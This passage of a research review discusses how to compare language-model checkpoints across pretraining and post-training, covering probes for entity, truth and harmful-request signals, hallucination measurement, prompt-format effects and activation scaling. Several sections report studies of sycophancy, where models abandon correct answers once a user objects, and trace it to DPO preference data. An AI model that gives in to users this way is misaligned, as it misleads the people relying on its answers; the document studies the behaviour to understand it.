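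In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. Meta's instruct model, which comes from a different lineage, had a rate of 44.9%. Treating it as the stage after Tülu 3 SFT would wrongly suggest that the later training made the model almost four times as likely to give in.

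Llama 3.1 Instruct is still useful if researchers compare it with the base model. A mechanism found in the base, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct has survived two independently designed forms of post-training. This is stronger evidence of persistence than finding it in two checkpoints from one lineage, where the later checkpoint inherits whatever the earlier one kept. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 need the same care, because their weights come from other model families.

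### Experiments on an open recipe

Comparing released checkpoints can show that something changed between two training stages, but rarely why. With the training data and code, researchers can change one part of a stage, rerun it and see whether the result changes. Post-training is the more practical stage to repeat because it is much shorter. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, while all of post-training took about nine days, including the search for good settings.

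In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) also repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. They were studying memorisation rather than hallucination, and wanted to know how strongly a model remembers a document it has seen once. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. The added documents replaced only 0.2% of the data segments, and the rest arrived in the same order as in one of the Allen Institute's own runs. The model from that run therefore served as a matched control that had seen none of the added documents. The researchers then put both models through the official SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, with the same data, order and random seeds.

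For the 4,832 pairs in the main set, they measured how much each document's log-probability had risen relative to the twin, then subtracted the excluded document's rise from the included document's. After mid-training, this advantage averaged 0.0221 nats per token. It fell to 70% of that value after SFT, then rose to 90% after DPO and was 89% after RLVR. A researcher who looked only at the SFT checkpoint would have concluded that post-training was erasing the memory, although most of the lost advantage returned after DPO.

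The effect on individual documents was much less stable than the average effect. A pair's advantage after mid-training had a correlation of 0.59 with its advantage after SFT and 0.32 with its advantage after RLVR. A hallucination probe's average accuracy could likewise stay steady across stages while the names it succeeds on change, so studies should also compare results for individual questions.

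Scientific papers that neither model had seen also became more likely under the retrained model, by 0.0421 per token, because it had seen many similar papers. That increase was larger than the 0.0232 that papers gained from being included. Without the excluded documents for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken familiarity with a type of text for memory of a document. Someone studying the entity signal could use the same design to add articles about invented people to one twin's training data and track whether the model comes to treat those people as known.

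Blank and colleagues used the Olmo 3 recipe to investigate why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave up its correct answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. Almost all of the increase came with DPO, although the preference data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user.

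Almost half of that data consists of pairs in which the large model Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model is itself much more likely to give in, with a rate of 13.6% against 0.6%. To test whether this difference was the cause, the researchers repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with different data or a different objective:

| Training from Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
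|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs alone | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by a GPT judge from many models' answers | 21.1% |
| SFT on the preferred answers in the full DPO data | 21.3% |
| Six other preference objectives | 32.4–44.5% |

Swapping the labels is the most informative test because it reverses the preference while keeping the prompts and answers the same. Across 15 pairs of models that wrote the answers, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The objective also mattered, since SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. That comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the SFT run used a learning rate five times as high.

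The researchers then changed only the answers in Tülu 3's DPO data. With the official answers, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. With answers from the two Qwen models to the same prompts, it raised the rate to 27.0%. The objective and starting checkpoint were the same, so DPO alone doesn't explain the increase in sycophancy. The finding also depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, which left little room for an increase.

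Repeated runs also show how much checkpoints can vary by chance. Kou and colleagues studied whether models adopt a user's dialect, and reran DPO on OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs that rewarded adopting it. Control runs received the same number of extra pairs in standard English to keep the amount of training equal. With up to 20,000 extra pairs, nothing changed. With 60,000, the models from all four runs adopted the dialect more than the controls, but the increase ranged from 0.023 to 0.090 on a scale where 1 means fully matching the user. Official releases usually contain only one run of each post-training stage, so a small difference between two released checkpoints may not reappear if someone repeats the training.

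### Which family suits which question

Some model families lack a checkpoint needed for these comparisons. Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model, so outside researchers cannot test whether its mechanisms existed before post-training. But because it can answer with or without written reasoning, they can compare the two modes using the same weights.

| Family | Public checkpoints | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
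|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Base; SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for Think and Instruct; RL-Zero at 7B | At which stage does a mechanism change on the way to a reasoning model? Is reinforcement learning alone enough to change it? | What would an instruct model without reasoning training look like? (This needs a new training run.) |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Base with many intermediate checkpoints; SFT, DPO, RLVR | Does a mechanism survive each step from base to instruct? Does changing the training data change it? | Does it survive in a dedicated reasoning model? |
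| Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 | Base, with Meta's permission; SFT, DPO, RLVR | Does a result from Olmo hold for a different base model? | How often did the base model see a given name? |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | Base at several points in pretraining; instruct | Does a similar mechanism appear in a separately pretrained open family? | Does it survive reasoning training? |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 from their own developers | Base and finished model | Does a mechanism survive post-training as a whole? | Which stage changed it? |
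| Qwen 3 32B | Finished model only | Does a signal act differently when the same weights write out their reasoning? | Did the mechanism exist before post-training? |

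## Dating a signal with a series of training checkpoints

Two checkpoints, one from before a training stage and one from after, can show that the entity signal and the habit of declining both appeared during that stage, but not which came first. A checkpoint series, meaning many checkpoints saved along one training run, can sometimes show the order. Suppose a probe separates known from unknown names by step 100,000, adding the "unknown" direction starts to change answers at step 300,000, and the model begins to decline only after SFT. In that case, the signal existed long before the model used it to decline. If refusals appeared before the signal, something else must have caused them at first.

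### Three curves and what they measure

Researchers plot three measures against the training step. The curves can look alike, but they answer different questions.

| Curve | What researchers do at each checkpoint | What a rise shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Train a new classifier on that checkpoint's activations | This kind of classifier can read the information more easily |
| Frozen probe | Apply a classifier from one checkpoint unchanged | The activations fit that particular classifier better |
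| The model's answers | Ask the questions and score the answers | The behaviour has changed, for whatever reason |

Only the refitted probe is suitable for dating a signal. A frozen probe tends to work best near the checkpoint it was trained on. If that is the final checkpoint, the probe's accuracy may rise across successive checkpoints even though the information was there all along in another direction, which makes the signal look more recent than it is. A probe frozen early in training can make a lasting signal appear to fade.

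Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured all three curves in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their prompts pair several names with one-word tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task. The pairs are random, so the model has to use the prompt rather than recall a fact. The study therefore provides evidence about method but not about invented birthdays.

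On 400 such prompts, the OLMo 2 7B base model failed 194 times. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Refitted probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. Because failures and probe accuracy both changed most during SFT, these four checkpoints cannot show whether the information became easier to read before the answers improved. That would require checkpoints saved during SFT.

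In an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model trained with rewards for code, recall with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while no trend was detected in the results of a refitted probe. The evidence is weak because it comes from five checkpoints of one run. With 300 prompts per checkpoint, the fall in recall is only about two standard errors if the prompts are independent.

A further analysis of training on code rewards did detect a fall in refitted probe accuracy, from 0.864 to 0.792, so failing to detect a trend is weak evidence that a signal stayed the same. Over the same steps, the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the loss measured with refitting. Some of the data and scripts behind these post-training results are not public, so the results are harder to check.

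### Truth probes on Olmo 3

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tracked a different signal, whether a stated fact is true. They built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". At each checkpoint they refitted a linear probe and measured its error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the error with a million training labels.

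| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1, the main pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2, mid-training | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base, after further training on long texts | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model (Instruct at 7B, Think at 32B) | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Mid-training lowered the 7B model's error by 30% in about 48,000 steps, after a main stage of 1.4 million steps. A researcher with only the released base model could not tell that so much of the improvement came late.

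The post-training checkpoints (SFT, DPO and final) are within 0.002 of each other at each size, so the gain was already there after SFT. The 7B model's SFT checkpoint had been through both Think SFT and Instruct SFT, and Wu and Wei did not probe the checkpoint between them, so we can't tell at which of the two stages the gain appeared. The 32B result is clearer because its SFT checkpoint had been through Think SFT alone.

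The number of labels also affects when the signal seems to appear. With 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 in the base model to 0.16 after SFT and 0.14 after DPO. With a million labels, DPO made almost no difference. DPO seems to have made the truth signal easier to find with few labels without making the two classes much more separable overall. Using more labels at some checkpoints than at others could make an effect of label count look like an effect of training.

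Wu and Wei chose the best layer separately for each probe, so the signal could move between layers without affecting the curve. They presented every statement as a user's chat message, even to the base models, so some of the improvement during mid-training and SFT may come from the model becoming familiar with that format. The series doesn't show when, or whether, the models began to use the signal in their answers.

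### Accuracy before the model has learned anything

A probe can also work long before the model has learned the concept. An exploratory forum report tracked directions for harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random initial weights to the Instruct model. AUROC was about 0.9 near initialization, before the model could have learned which requests were harmful. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different words. Even a network with random weights turns different tokens into different vectors, which a probe can separate.

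The researchers then had a language model reword the test prompts to avoid the vocabulary of the training prompts. AUROC at some early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for several kinds of harm but stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy. Other cues, such as sentence structure, evidently remained. On one test set whose harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, the untrained checkpoint scored near chance.

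The same error can affect the entity signal. If invented names contain rarer tokens than real ones, a probe may separate them at step 0, before the model has learned anything about the people. An untrained checkpoint is therefore a useful control, and testing it takes little compute. If the probe already works there, the prompts need fixing before anyone dates the signal.

### When knowledge, truth and hallucination appear

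Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked hallucination directly. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people and measured how well the models predicted details such as a birthplace or university. The models first learned how common each answer was. Their performance then stayed flat before they began to learn facts about individuals. The same three phases appeared across model sizes and learning rates.

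To measure hallucination, the researchers tested the models on people who were not in the training data. A model with no information about a person minimizes its loss by matching the overall distribution of answers. With 100 equally common universities, it should give each a probability of 1%, for an average loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A higher loss means the model gives too much probability to wrong answers. The models became overconfident in this way as soon as they began learning facts about the people in the training data. They were still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so their confidence gave some indication of whether a person was in the training data.

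A signal for truth can develop well after a model has memorised the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of facts. In 99% of pairs both facts were true, and in the rest both answers were random. The model memorised the true facts within about 1,000 batches, but a refitted probe could distinguish true first facts from false ones only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer to the second fact when the first was false.

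The delay makes sense because the model gains little from tracking truth in such data. If ρ is the share of true pairs and there are very many possible answers, knowing whether a pair is true reduces the loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the pairs are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. As expected, raising ρ delayed the signal. Small transformers trained on real facts in ordinary sentences also memorised first and separated true from false later. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one way a truth signal can arise, and large models trained on natural text may follow another.

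Researchers can also use a series of post-training checkpoints to track individual hallucinations. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) grouped questions by when a model first hallucinated about them, then scored every group at every checkpoint. Scores generally rose after the hallucinations appeared. Groups whose hallucinations had not yet appeared serve as a control for those whose hallucinations had. In one Qwen3 run, the earliest group's score rose from 66.3 to 69.9 by the first checkpoint, while the average over all groups rose from 65.2 to 69.0. Most of the increase by that checkpoint was therefore not specific to facts the model had already hallucinated.

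### Following components through training

Repeating an intervention at each checkpoint shows when a component begins to affect the model's behavior. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) did this for attention heads that detect repeated tokens in OLMo 2. The 1B model could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested, and disabling 16 of these heads removed its preference for that label. The model learned much later in training to withhold a label when none had been repeated.

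On prompts without a repeated label, disabling the heads made the 7B model more likely to give a label early in training, but less likely once it was trained. The same experiments on Pythia 1.4B could not establish any order because that model performed at chance at every checkpoint.

*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed factual recall in OLMo 7B during pretraining and found that some attention heads changed function, while the feed-forward layers were more stable. The model also learned facts about locations sooner than facts that depend on names. The entity signal could therefore appear at different times for cities and players. A head that reads the signal in the final model may also have had a different function earlier in training.

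Crosscoders can follow features across checkpoints without labels chosen in advance. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, with shared latents but a separate direction for each latent at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and estimated each latent's effect on the output. As training progressed, detectors for particular tokens gave way to more general grammatical ones. The same method could help date a latent for unknown names, although more latents went unused when the checkpoints were far apart.

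### Gaps, stage boundaries and single runs

A series can date a change only to the interval between two tested checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model size, according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), but many studies test far fewer. Wu and Wei tested the 7B model at steps 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 700,000 and at the end of stage 1, step 1,413,814. The last interval covers half the stage but looks short on a logarithmic axis. If a signal and a behaviour both appear within it, their order is unknown. Researchers can test widely spaced checkpoints first and add more where the curves change. They should also confirm that the checkpoint files differ, since Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia 2.8B because of duplicate weights.

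When a new training stage begins, the data and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, often change together. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during mid-training, and this can improve a model even if the data stay the same. The fall in the Olmo 3 truth-probe error could therefore come from the new data, the lower learning rate or both. To separate these effects, researchers could continue training two copies of the last stage 1 checkpoint with the same falling learning rate, one on the mid-training data and the other on ordinary pretraining text.

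Most public checkpoint series also come from a single training run. Wu and Wei used three random seeds, but these changed the probe's training examples, not the language model. Adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't replace repeated runs, because each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before. Slow random drift can therefore produce a smooth trend, and a test that treats every order of the checkpoints as equally likely will then overstate the evidence. The frozen probe in the code-reward run had a p-value of 0.0004 on such a test, but that doesn't show that a second run would follow the same path. Trott found that certain attention heads appeared at similar times in Pythia models with different starting weights, which is encouraging, but hallucination signals still have to be tested in repeated runs.

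### Does order in time show cause?

If a signal appears before a behaviour, the behaviour cannot have caused the signal to appear. But the signal may not have caused the behaviour either, because a broader change in the model could have produced both. In the harmfulness series, the directions for different kinds of harm and the average activation for harmless prompts all changed at the same checkpoints.

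The measures also differ in sensitivity, because a probe can improve gradually while an answer changes only when one option overtakes all the others. On the prompts that Pythia 1.4B got wrong, the correct task ranked second 5% of the time at step 1,000 and 22% at step 143,000. Its median gap to the winning answer shrank from 2.9 to 1.6 logits. Counting correct answers alone would miss this progress, so it is better to plot the gap as well.

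Even a dense series of checkpoints may not show which of two changes came first. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested every public Pythia 1.4B checkpoint and estimated that the onsets of probe accuracy and correct answers differed by about 15% in training steps, but the confidence interval included no difference. Probe accuracy was also above chance at the first checkpoint, so its true onset may have been earlier.

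Interventions along the series give stronger evidence. At three Pythia 1.4B checkpoints, the same researchers took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and steered its activations towards the correct answer. This repaired 3% of the errors at step 1,000, 80% at step 8,000 and 89% at step 143,000, while random directions never repaired more than 8%. At step 8,000 the model was right only 26% of the time without steering, so its later layers could respond to the direction well before it usually answered correctly. This response developed more slowly in Pythia 6.9B, where steering repaired 46% of errors at step 8,000. The steered layer also varied between checkpoints, which may account for part of the change in repair rate.

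Zucchet and colleagues suspected that performance stayed flat because the model had not yet formed attention patterns that connect a person's name to the requested detail. To test whether this was the cause, they trained new models from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with those from a saved checkpoint of an earlier run. With patterns from after the flat period, the new models learned facts without the delay. They learned more slowly with patterns from the first 1,000 steps than with patterns from an untrained model.

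A similar experiment could test whether the entity signal helps a model learn to decline. Researchers would run the same SFT on two base checkpoints, one from before the signal appears and one from after, and compare how well each learns to decline questions about unknown people. A clear advantage for the later checkpoint would support a causal role, but that checkpoint would also know more facts, which could explain the advantage. To test for this, they could remove the signal from the later checkpoint throughout SFT and see whether the advantage disappears.

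## Giving different checkpoints the same test

Comparing checkpoints assumes that each takes the same test, but the same question can be a different task for each. If a base model receives "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" as plain text, it may continue with more quiz questions. An instruct model is trained to receive questions in its chat format, or template. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before answering, so if the test stops it after 20 tokens, it will not have answered.

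### Choosing a prompt format

The simplest option is to give every checkpoint the same plain prompt, without a chat template. This keeps the text constant, but the format differs from the one used in post-training. In a résumé-screening task, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports a validity score of 0.622 for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with plain prompts and 0.781 with its chat template.

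Researchers can instead give each model its own format, which is closer to how people use it, but the wording often changes too. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave base models a statement to complete and instruct models a direct question. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) used different instructions for base and instruct models, although both sets asked for reasoning before the answer. A model's own format also doesn't always give the best results. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the chat template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions in all six models tested.

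Few-shot prompts, which begin with a few answered questions, show a base model what kind of answer to give. But the examples can also change how often a model hallucinates. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on trivia questions that each had answered correctly in all six earlier attempts. The models got 4% to 5% of these questions wrong when given one example and an instruction to be factual, and 11% to 18% wrong when given three wrongly answered examples. Examples that always supply an answer may similarly make a model less likely to decline to answer. A test of the entity signal should therefore include some examples about invented people, answered with "I don't know", and use the same examples for every checkpoint.

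A crossed design runs each checkpoint in both the plain and the chat format, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three of the four combinations. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Base, plain few-shot prompt | Instruct, same plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
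|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues' counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Switching from base to instruct with the same prompt produced 51% of the total increase in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama. The rest appeared when the researchers added the chat template. They did not run the base models with the template, so we can't tell whether it would have made those models more confident too. The counts also seem sensitive to the setup, since another comparison in the same paper gives 1,768 confident errors for the instruct version of Qwen3 8B.

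*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested all four combinations on a different problem, predicting what people would do in strategic games. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts. When each model used its own format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, or 9.7 wins for each loss. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both used plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both used the chat template. The base models' advantage therefore comes largely from their weights, but comparing models only in their own formats would have made it look almost twice as large.

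Shapira and colleagues also excluded a pair if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers. A similar check is useful for hallucination tests, because if a base model writes a quiz instead of answering the question, the test hasn't measured whether it would invent a birthday.

For a matched triple, researchers can run all three checkpoints with both a plain few-shot prompt and the chat template, and run the reasoning model with and without its written reasoning. If a signal differs between checkpoints in every format, training is the likely cause. If it differs in only one format, researchers should report that the result depends on the format.

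### Own answers and fixed answers

Checkpoints make different errors even with identical prompts, so the classes that a probe has to separate also differ. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 100 questions and each gets 50 wrong, but they share only 30 errors. Both are then right on 30 questions, and only one is right on the other 40.

Suppose also that both checkpoints carry exactly the same internal signal, which is on for the 50 questions the source gets wrong and off for the rest. On the source, a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1. On the target, the signal is on for 30 of the 50 errors and for 20 of the 50 correct answers. A random error therefore scores higher than a random correct answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They tie with probability 0.48, and ties count half, so

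AUROC = 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60

The probe seems to have almost failed, although no activation changed. The result shows that the signal poorly predicts the target's errors, but not that training altered the signal.

If the researchers keep only the 60 questions with the same outcome in both checkpoints, the AUROC returns to 1. But this check is also biased, because the errors that both checkpoints make probably involve the most obscure people, who are the easiest to separate from famous ones. A study should report results for both the full set of questions and this subset.

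The overlap in this example, measured by the Jaccard index, is 30/70, or 0.43. Simhi and colleagues found overlaps of 0.1 to 0.36 between unrelated models on questions both models could answer correctly. Matched checkpoints probably share more of their errors, but researchers need to measure the overlap.

The alternative is to have every checkpoint read the same fixed answers. This is technically easy. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that feeding a saved prompt and answer back into a model reconstructs the activations it would have had while writing that answer. The labels are then the same for every checkpoint, because an answer's truth doesn't depend on which model reads it. But this tests whether a model is reading something false rather than whether it is inventing something.

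Probes trained on artificial errors can miss real ones. CH-Wang and colleagues collected hallucinations that Llama 2 13B had produced, and created others by editing texts or the information they were based on. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of detections that were correct. On restaurant descriptions the model had written, a probe trained on the model's own hallucinations scored 0.90, while one trained on artificial hallucinations scored 0.71, the same as random guessing at the best rate. Simhi and colleagues likewise found that classifiers always detected a model's errors better when trained on that model's own wrong answers than on wrong answers invented for a generic dataset.

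Naturally written answers from another model seem to work much better. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, collected long answers from five instruct models and had Claude check the names, dates and citations in them by web search. They trained a probe for each model on its own answers, then tested the probe as that model read the others' answers. The probes' AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. A probe for Mistral Small 24B also did about as well when they trained it on answers from Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Claude's labels agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 entities.

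These experiments tested each probe on text from other models, but always using activations from the model it was trained on. Applying a probe to another model's activations is much harder. *CHORD* (2026) applied three kinds of hallucination classifier directly across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and their AUROC fell close to chance. These models don't share pretrained weights, so the failure doesn't predict what will happen within a matched triple, but it does show that a probe's success on another model's annotated answers is no evidence that the frozen probe will transfer to that model's activations.

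### What an observer model can detect

Some studies use an observer model, which reads finished answers that it did not write. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained one probe on the activations of Qwen2.5 14B to detect claims that a source text did not support. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.811 to 0.916 on answers from six models. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

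In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 9B as the observer and reported an F1 of 0.99 on news summaries into which a GPT-4.1 model had inserted false details. F1 was 0.75 on stories for which o4-mini had written a contradictory ending. They warn that deliberately generated hallucinations may contain patterns that make them easier to detect than natural ones.

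It is unclear whether an observer model can detect hallucinations better than the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to locate the first token of each hallucination in answers from Mistral 7B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 0.005. With the best classifier, activations from the much smaller SmolLM2 scored 0.242 and Mistral's own scored 0.221. With a simpler classifier, Mistral's activations did better, at 0.172 against 0.130. The test contained only 57 first tokens of hallucinations and used one random seed, so these differences could easily be noise.

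An observer model only reads an answer that another model wrote, so its activations cannot have caused the answer to be false. If a probe works equally well on the instruct model's activations as it writes its answers and on the base model's activations as it reads them, both models may only be recognising false text. To study what makes a model hallucinate, researchers need that model's own answers, and ideally activations from before the answer begins. Fixed answers are still a useful control because they keep the labels the same across checkpoints.

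With three checkpoints, both tests form a grid of nine combinations, with each checkpoint reading the answers of all three. If probes do badly on one checkpoint's answers whichever checkpoint reads them, that suggests a difference in the text, but if they do badly whenever a particular checkpoint is reading, that suggests a difference in its activations. Obeso and colleagues found both patterns in their grid of five models. Probes on larger models consistently did better, and every probe did better on text from smaller models.

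### When a checkpoint declines to answer

A checkpoint that declines more questions has fewer chances to hallucinate, and the questions it still answers are not a random sample. Suppose a signal of ignorance has three levels, and a base model answers all 100 questions as follows:

| Signal | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 |

The signal separates wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.92. Now suppose the instruct model has exactly the same signal and the same knowledge, but declines the 30 questions at level 2. Its measured AUROC depends entirely on how the researchers count those refusals:

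| Treatment of the 30 refusals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.80 |
| Count them with the right answers, as "not hallucinated" | 0.50 |
| Count them with the wrong answers, as "did not know" | 0.92 |

After post-training, the model declines to answer where the signal is strongest, as a working refusal mechanism should. Dropping the refusals therefore makes the signal appear to have weakened. The 0.50 is even more misleading because it suggests that the signal has disappeared.

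Researchers should therefore record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as the factual test SimpleQA does, and report how many questions each checkpoint attempted. On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. They then stopped an answer whenever a probe's score crossed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose as the model attempted fewer questions, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, so fewer hallucinations alone would be a poor measure of improvement.

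For the entity signal, it is better to label facts by whether each checkpoint can recall them than by whether it hallucinated. Simhi and colleagues generated six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five by sampling. They labelled a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. Running this test on each checkpoint separately can also label questions that the checkpoint declines in the main test, as long as it attempts an answer in the knowledge test. If it still declines, whether it can recall the fact remains uncertain. Answers cut off before the model finishes reasoning need their own category, because they are neither refusals nor errors.

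### Matching token positions

A probe also has to read the same place in each prompt. Counting tokens from the beginning doesn't work, because a chat template adds tokens before the question. The last token is no better, since it may be a question mark in one format and a marker for the assistant's turn in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for a bare statement with probes for a request to judge it, but one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a colon. Any difference between those probes could come partly from the final token.

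The choice of token position can matter more than the training stage. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged activations over the whole answer, their probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 in cross-validation, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 at the second-to-last token. At the last token before the answer, the probes were close to chance at 0.52, as expected for an observer that has not yet read the answer.

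A safer method is to locate the same words in the text and then find their tokens. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with character positions to match words between models with image input and different tokenizers. In the running example, the researchers would find "Wilson Brown" in each prompt and read the activation at the last token of the name. Nothing after "Brown", including the end of the user's turn and any written reasoning, can affect the activation there, so only the text before the name can create a format difference. Positions within the reasoning itself are harder to match, because each model writes a different text.

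### Changes in activation scale

Post-training can shift or stretch activations without changing how a probe ranks names. Suppose a probe gives known names a score of −1 and unknown names +1 in the base model, with a threshold of 0. If the scores become 2 and 4 in the instruct model, the probe classifies every name as unknown, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls from 100% to 50%. Its AUROC is still 1, because every unknown name still scores higher than every known one.

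AUROC is therefore a better main measure than accuracy at a fixed threshold. F1 has the further problem that it depends on how common hallucinations are. For the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of cases, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had an F1 of about 0.40 at its default threshold, although its AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.82.

AUROC can still mislead if researchers combine answers from different models, so they need to calculate it separately for each checkpoint. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe averaged 0.857 across the six models but scored 0.894 when they pooled all the answers. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%, so the pooled score also reflected how well the probe distinguished models that hallucinated often from those that rarely did.

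Standardizing activations corrects for simple changes in scale. For each dimension, researchers subtract the checkpoint's mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Subtracting a checkpoint's mean activation shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, so it can correct a misplaced threshold but cannot change the AUROC. Dividing by each dimension's standard deviation can change the AUROC, because it alters how much each dimension contributes to the score. The means and standard deviations should come from the same questions for every checkpoint, since a set with more unknown names would have a different mean. It is best to report results with and without standardization. A probe that works only on standardized activations may still show that the signal exists, but a monitor that applies it to raw activations would fail.

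Numerical precision should match too. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precision for training and testing, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, a drop large enough to be mistaken for an effect of post-training.

Shi and colleagues went beyond standardization by using two models' activations for the same words to learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Such a map can correct for a rotated direction as well as a change of scale. If a frozen probe works only after this step, the target model's activations contain related information, but not necessarily along the source model's direction.

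## Probe accuracy as evidence of transfer

A frozen probe may score well on the target checkpoint because the target represents the information as the source did, because the target's classes are easier to separate, or because the wording of the questions reveals the answer. A report needs four scores to distinguish these explanations: the source probe on the source, the frozen probe on the target, a probe refitted on the target, and a control.

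### Four numbers and the gaps between them

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured all four, but for harmful requests rather than hallucination. The source model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The targets were Meta's instruct model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the same base on a stronger model's reasoning. The prompts came from XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The control was a classifier given only the text.

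| AUROC | Instruct as target | Distilled reasoning model as target |
|---|---|---|
| Base probe on the base model | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Base probe, frozen, on the target | 0.925 | 0.897 |
| Probe refitted on the target | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.728 |

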